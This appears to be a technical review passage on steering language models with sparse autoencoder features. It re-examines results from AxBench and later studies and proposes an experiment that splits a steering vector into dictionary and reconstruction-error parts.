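Wu and colleagues steered the chat-tuned Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on the base model. If chat tuning moved the relevant directions, those SAEs would be at a disadvantage. For the 9B model, they list an SAE for the chat-tuned version. The average SAE score was 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model, so the matching SAE brought no visible benefit. The models and dictionary sizes also differ, so this isn't a clean test, but the mismatch between SAE and model is unlikely to be the main problem.

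Poor labels are a more serious possibility. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels favour concepts tied to particular tokens and miss more abstract ones. Suppose a feature fires on the word "bank" in financial news but is labelled "discussions of economic policy". Steering with it might fill the text with the word "bank", and the judge would give a low concept rating even though steering produced what the feature's direction encodes.

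The SAE-A row tests part of this explanation. This method picks the feature whose activation best separates training texts with the concept from those without it, rather than relying on the feature's label. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the supervised methods, but steering fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that detects the concept better therefore doesn't necessarily steer better. This agrees with the proof by Guo, Li and Chen that natural activations don't in general determine an edit's effect.

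The AUROC may overstate how well the chosen features match their concepts. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on the same task, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in text written by language models. A feature could also score well by responding to such regularities.

### Choosing features by what they do to the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that many of the features *AxBench* used were unsuitable for steering. It distinguishes features that mainly detect patterns in the input from features that mainly promote particular words in the output.

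Their output score measures the second property. For each feature, they use the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that the decoder direction most directly promotes: they apply the final normalisation to the direction, then multiply the result by the model's output weights. They then run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature strongly activated. The score is the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens, weighted by its rank. The matching input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also among the 20.

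Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tend to be high in early layers and output scores in late ones. One feature at layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect on the topic, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for words about hair, and steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A label based on inputs could therefore describe the layer 8 feature accurately but be useless for choosing an edit.

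Arad and colleagues reran the *AxBench* concepts on Gemma-2-9B and dropped features with low output scores. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues.

| Result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
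| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly threefold, but 29% of the rise at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31 came from rerunning the benchmark, before they filtered anything. Within their own runs, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain why the rerun scored higher. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, and matched the type of instruction to the concept. They also combined the ratings in a different order, which can raise the score by itself. Suppose one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each has a harmonic mean of 0, so their average score is 0. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's responses,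 which gives 1, 1 and 2. The harmonic mean of those averages is 1.2, although neither response succeeded. For the same ratings, averaging first never gives a lower score than averaging the harmonic means of individual responses.

Their baselines, including ReFT-r1, are the published figures from Wu and colleagues. Each concept is tied to one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept, while the ReFT-r1 average covers all 500 concepts. Some of the remaining concepts may be easier for every method, so the table doesn't show that filtered SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

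The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is more informative. It shows that some SAE features steer towards their labels much better than others, and that a test of their effect on the output can identify the better ones with little compute. But when the filter drops a concept, the comparison doesn't show whether another feature would have worked or whether the information was in the reconstruction error.

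Arad and colleagues' published steering formula decodes the edited feature strengths and passes on the result without adding the reconstruction error back. If their code follows the formula, all their SAE runs used write-back. The filtered and unfiltered runs would both lose the error, so this wouldn't invalidate the comparison between them, but it would be another difference from the original benchmark.

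### Better labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and they looked for pairs of features and tags where a high share predicted the tag. They required at least 50 posts with the tag, removed features with very low output scores, and kept the best 50 pairs.

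Jørgensen and Hansen tested the pairs at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, after choosing their settings using only layer 32 and seven of the forums. With several forums, the average score was close to the LoRA score reported by Wu and colleagues but still below the score for prompting. On the concept rating alone, feature steering closed most of its gap with prompting. When they steered with 100 random features and used the features' Neuronpedia labels, the results largely agreed with the low scores from the original benchmark, so a more lenient setup is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

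The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score comes from concepts such as those on Neuronpedia, while the new concepts are short topic tags. Prompting also improved with the tags, probably because simple topics are easier to insert into a response. LoRA would probably improve too, but it was not retrained on the new concepts.

The selection also favours the SAE because a tag enters the test only if some feature already matches it well. The top 50 pairs therefore leave out tags that have no such feature because their information is in the reconstruction error or spread across too many features. The experiment shows that SAE features can steer well where the dictionary covers the concept, but not how often the dictionary fails to cover it.

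An ablation partly separates the effect of labels from that of feature choice. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features their method had selected but restored their original Neuronpedia labels. These features still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter, so the old labels were not the only problem. The filter brought only a modest improvement, so the features were often good for steering even though the rest of the selection used only the inputs. This is in tension with the SAE-A result, but SAE-A must find a feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the best matches.

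Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength separately for each pair, and Wu and colleagues report doing the same for each concept in *AxBench*. The two studies therefore don't differ in this respect, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen did use 20 instructions per pair instead of ten, which makes their choice of strength more reliable.

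Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that SAEs steer badly because too few features are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen's main SAEs had only about 10 active features per token, but using denser SAEs made little difference to steering, which counts against a strong version of this idea. The evidence is indirect because their method selects new features and tags for each SAE, so the comparison involves different concepts.

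Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well when they applied the method with a public set of SAEs for that model. They also found that the judge made mistakes. In one case, a Spain feature made the model write a code comment and a greeting in Spanish, but the judge gave the response 0 for the concept.

### Concepts spread over many features

A single feature may steer poorly because it holds only part of a concept, with the rest spread across other features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied steering vectors built from many features. They first ranked features by how differently they behaved on texts with and without the desired behaviour, and added up the decoder directions of the highest-ranked ones.

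Adding more features helped at first, then stopped helping and sometimes made the results worse. The ranking also missed useful features. In one test, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

They suggest that feature splitting is the cause. If an SAE has divided "anger" into several narrow features, some of them may rank low because they rarely fire, even though their directions steer just as well. Their method starts with the highest-ranked features and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving less similar ones smaller weights. On a detoxification task, success rates were 2 to 6 percentage points higher with these neighbours than with random features from the same pool in their place.

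Their main comparison is between vectors made only of SAE features and a difference-in-means vector from whole activations, which makes it useful for judging the role of the error. The tasks were to steer the model when a text contradicted what the model had learned, change the sentiment of its output, and reduce the output's toxicity. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Vector | Llama-2-7B: conflict, sentiment, toxicity | Gemma-2-2B: conflict, sentiment, toxicity |
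|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1, 38.2, 62.8 | 41.1, 38.5, 62.5 |
| Difference-in-means, whole activation | 63.6, 45.0, 67.9 | 60.3, 42.5, 70.8 |
| SAE features with the largest mean differences | 68.5, 59.7, 80.8 | 58.5, 46.9, 73.8 |
| The same method with neighbours | 68.6, 62.7, 85.3 | 59.7, 47.5, 73.8 |

Vectors built without the error did better in five of the six comparisons. If the error held most of the information needed for steering, leaving it out should have made the results worse more often. For these three behaviours, many features together seem to carry enough of that information.

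The SAE vector differs from the whole-activation vector in more than the missing error. For a feature that is more active on texts with the behaviour, the formula uses its mean strength on those texts instead of the difference between its means on those texts and the others. A feature that averages 5 on texts with the behaviour and 4 on the others therefore contributes 5 times its direction instead of 1. This can lengthen the vector and change its direction. On Llama-2-7B's sentiment task, the SAE vector reduced the fluency measure from 4.37 to 3.98, as a larger step might. A different way of ranking features reached 65.6% on the same task with a fluency of 4.26, so step size may not explain the whole advantage.

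Adding a feature's neighbours doesn't always recover a concept that is split across features. For example, one of the top features for detoxification was about differing perspectives in relationships, and one of its neighbours was about technical errors in programming.

### Filtering a steering vector through an SAE

Another approach keeps the baseline vector but tries to remove what is irrelevant to the concept. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) encode each training text and zero all but the k features whose mean strengths differ most between the two sets. They decode the result and add the original error back, then use these filtered activations to compute the difference-in-means vector or train a linear probe.

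The noise that this method removes consists of low-ranked features, not the reconstruction error. In the notation used here, the filtered difference-in-means vector is

v′ = Σ (change in mean zᵢ)dᵢ over the k selected features + change in mean e

Filtering leaves the error's contribution intact, so the error makes up a larger share of the vector afterwards. Suppose the selected features, the other features and the error contribute perpendicular parts with squared lengths of 9, 16 and 4. The error supplies 4 ÷ 29, or 14%, of the squared length before filtering and 4 ÷ 13, or 31%, afterwards. If v′ steers better than the original vector at the same length, the reason could be that irrelevant features are gone or that the error has more weight, so the result would not show that removing the error helps.

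The evidence for an improvement is also mixed. Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with 50 prompts for each. They counted how many more responses showed the desired behaviour with steering than without it. The table shows their success rates averaged over the six behaviours.

| Vector | Unfiltered | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
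|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Filtering raised the average for difference-in-means at three of the four values of k, but lowered the average for probes at all four. Zhao and colleagues report more favourable results because they compare the filtered vector at the best k for each behaviour with the unfiltered vector. With 50 prompts, one response changes a success rate by 2 percentage points, so the best of four noisy results will often beat a single unfiltered result by chance.

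In another test, putting the removed features back at increasing strength generally made steering worse. This shows that amplifying those features can harm steering, but it is weaker evidence that they harm it at their natural strength.

#### Why encoding the vector itself can mislead

A quicker way to decompose a steering vector is to pass it through the SAE's encoder. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) examine this method in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, which Wu and colleagues cite among studies with mixed results for steering. The toy model shows two ways this decomposition can fail.

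The toy encoder subtracts 0.2 from the first entry and sets negative results to zero. It gives strengths of 1.8 and 0.8 on the two texts, so the feature's strength differs by 1. Encoding the difference vector (1, 1) gives only 0.8, because the encoder subtracts its offset from the difference. When the texts are encoded separately, the offset cancels when one strength is subtracted from the other. An encoder learns its offsets and thresholds from full activations, and a difference between activations can be far from anything in its training data.

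Steering away from the concept means reversing the vector to (−1, −1). The feature should then change by −1, but feature strengths can't be negative, so encoding the vector gives a strength of 0 and leaves the whole vector in the error. A researcher might conclude that the dictionary explains none of this vector, when it explains half of its squared length.

Both problems disappear if the experimenter encodes each text separately, averages the strengths, and only then subtracts.

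### Splitting a baseline vector

That calculation also provides the experiment that could separate missing information in the error from a poor choice of feature. The difference-in-means vector v splits exactly into a dictionary part and a remainder:

v = v_D + v_E

v_D = Σᵢ (mean zᵢ with the concept − mean zᵢ without it)dᵢ

v_E = mean e with the concept − mean e without it

The decoder bias cancels. The experimenter scales v, v_D and v_E to the same length, steers with each over the same range of strengths, and scores the responses as in *AxBench*. Liu and colleagues compared a vector similar to v_D with v, and Zhao and colleagues compared v with a version that keeps v_E and part of v_D. Neither group steered with v_E alone.

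| Result at equal length | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| v_D steers about as well as v, and v_E no better than an unrelated vector | The features hold the useful information, and a single feature fails because it is the wrong one or only one of many. |
| v_E steers about as well as v, and v_D poorly | The error holds much of the useful information. |
| Both parts steer well | Features and error carry similar information. |
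| Only v steers well | The parts work mainly in combination. |

Comparing directions at equal length tests how effective each one is, but not how much it contributes to v. Suppose v has length 10 and splits into two perpendicular parts, v_E with length 2 and the other with length 9.8. To match v's length, the experimenter has to make v_E five times longer. It might then steer well even though it contributes little to v's effect. The experimenter should therefore also add each part without rescaling it to match v, using the strength that worked best for v.

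v_E could also steer well because of an encoder mistake. If the encoder returns 90% of every correct strength, and there is no other error, v_E is one ninth of v_D. After scaling, the two parts are identical and steer equally well, even though no concept is missing from the dictionary. The experimenter should check the cosine similarity between the parts before steering, and repeat the test with the component of v_E along v_D removed.

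If one model writes the texts with the concept and another writes those without it, as in *AxBench*, v_E may include the difference between the models' styles. Using the same model and instructions for both sets reduces this problem. With 72 texts in each set, v_E may also be partly noise. To check, the experimenter can compute it separately from two halves of the texts and see whether the results point in similar directions. As a control, she can use the v_E of an unrelated concept, scaled to the same length. This is a fairer comparison than a random direction because it also comes from real errors.

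The dictionary part can be split further into the contributions of the labelled feature and all the other features. If v_D steers well but the labelled feature alone does not, ranking the other features by their contribution shows which of them might represent the rest of the concept. If v_D also steers badly, a better choice of existing features may still help, because v_D weights features by how they vary across texts rather than by their effect on the output. ReFT-r1 improved on difference-in-means by training for the effect on the output. An experimenter could do the same within the dictionary by training the weights of a small set of decoder directions to make responses with the concept more likely.

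This test is informative only if the set of directions is small, because a dictionary with many more directions than the activation has entries can usually reproduce any vector, including v_E, if the weights are unrestricted. If a few directions matched ReFT-r1 on the same concepts, the SAE would have contained what was needed for steering, and the labelled feature's low score would reflect how that feature was chosen.
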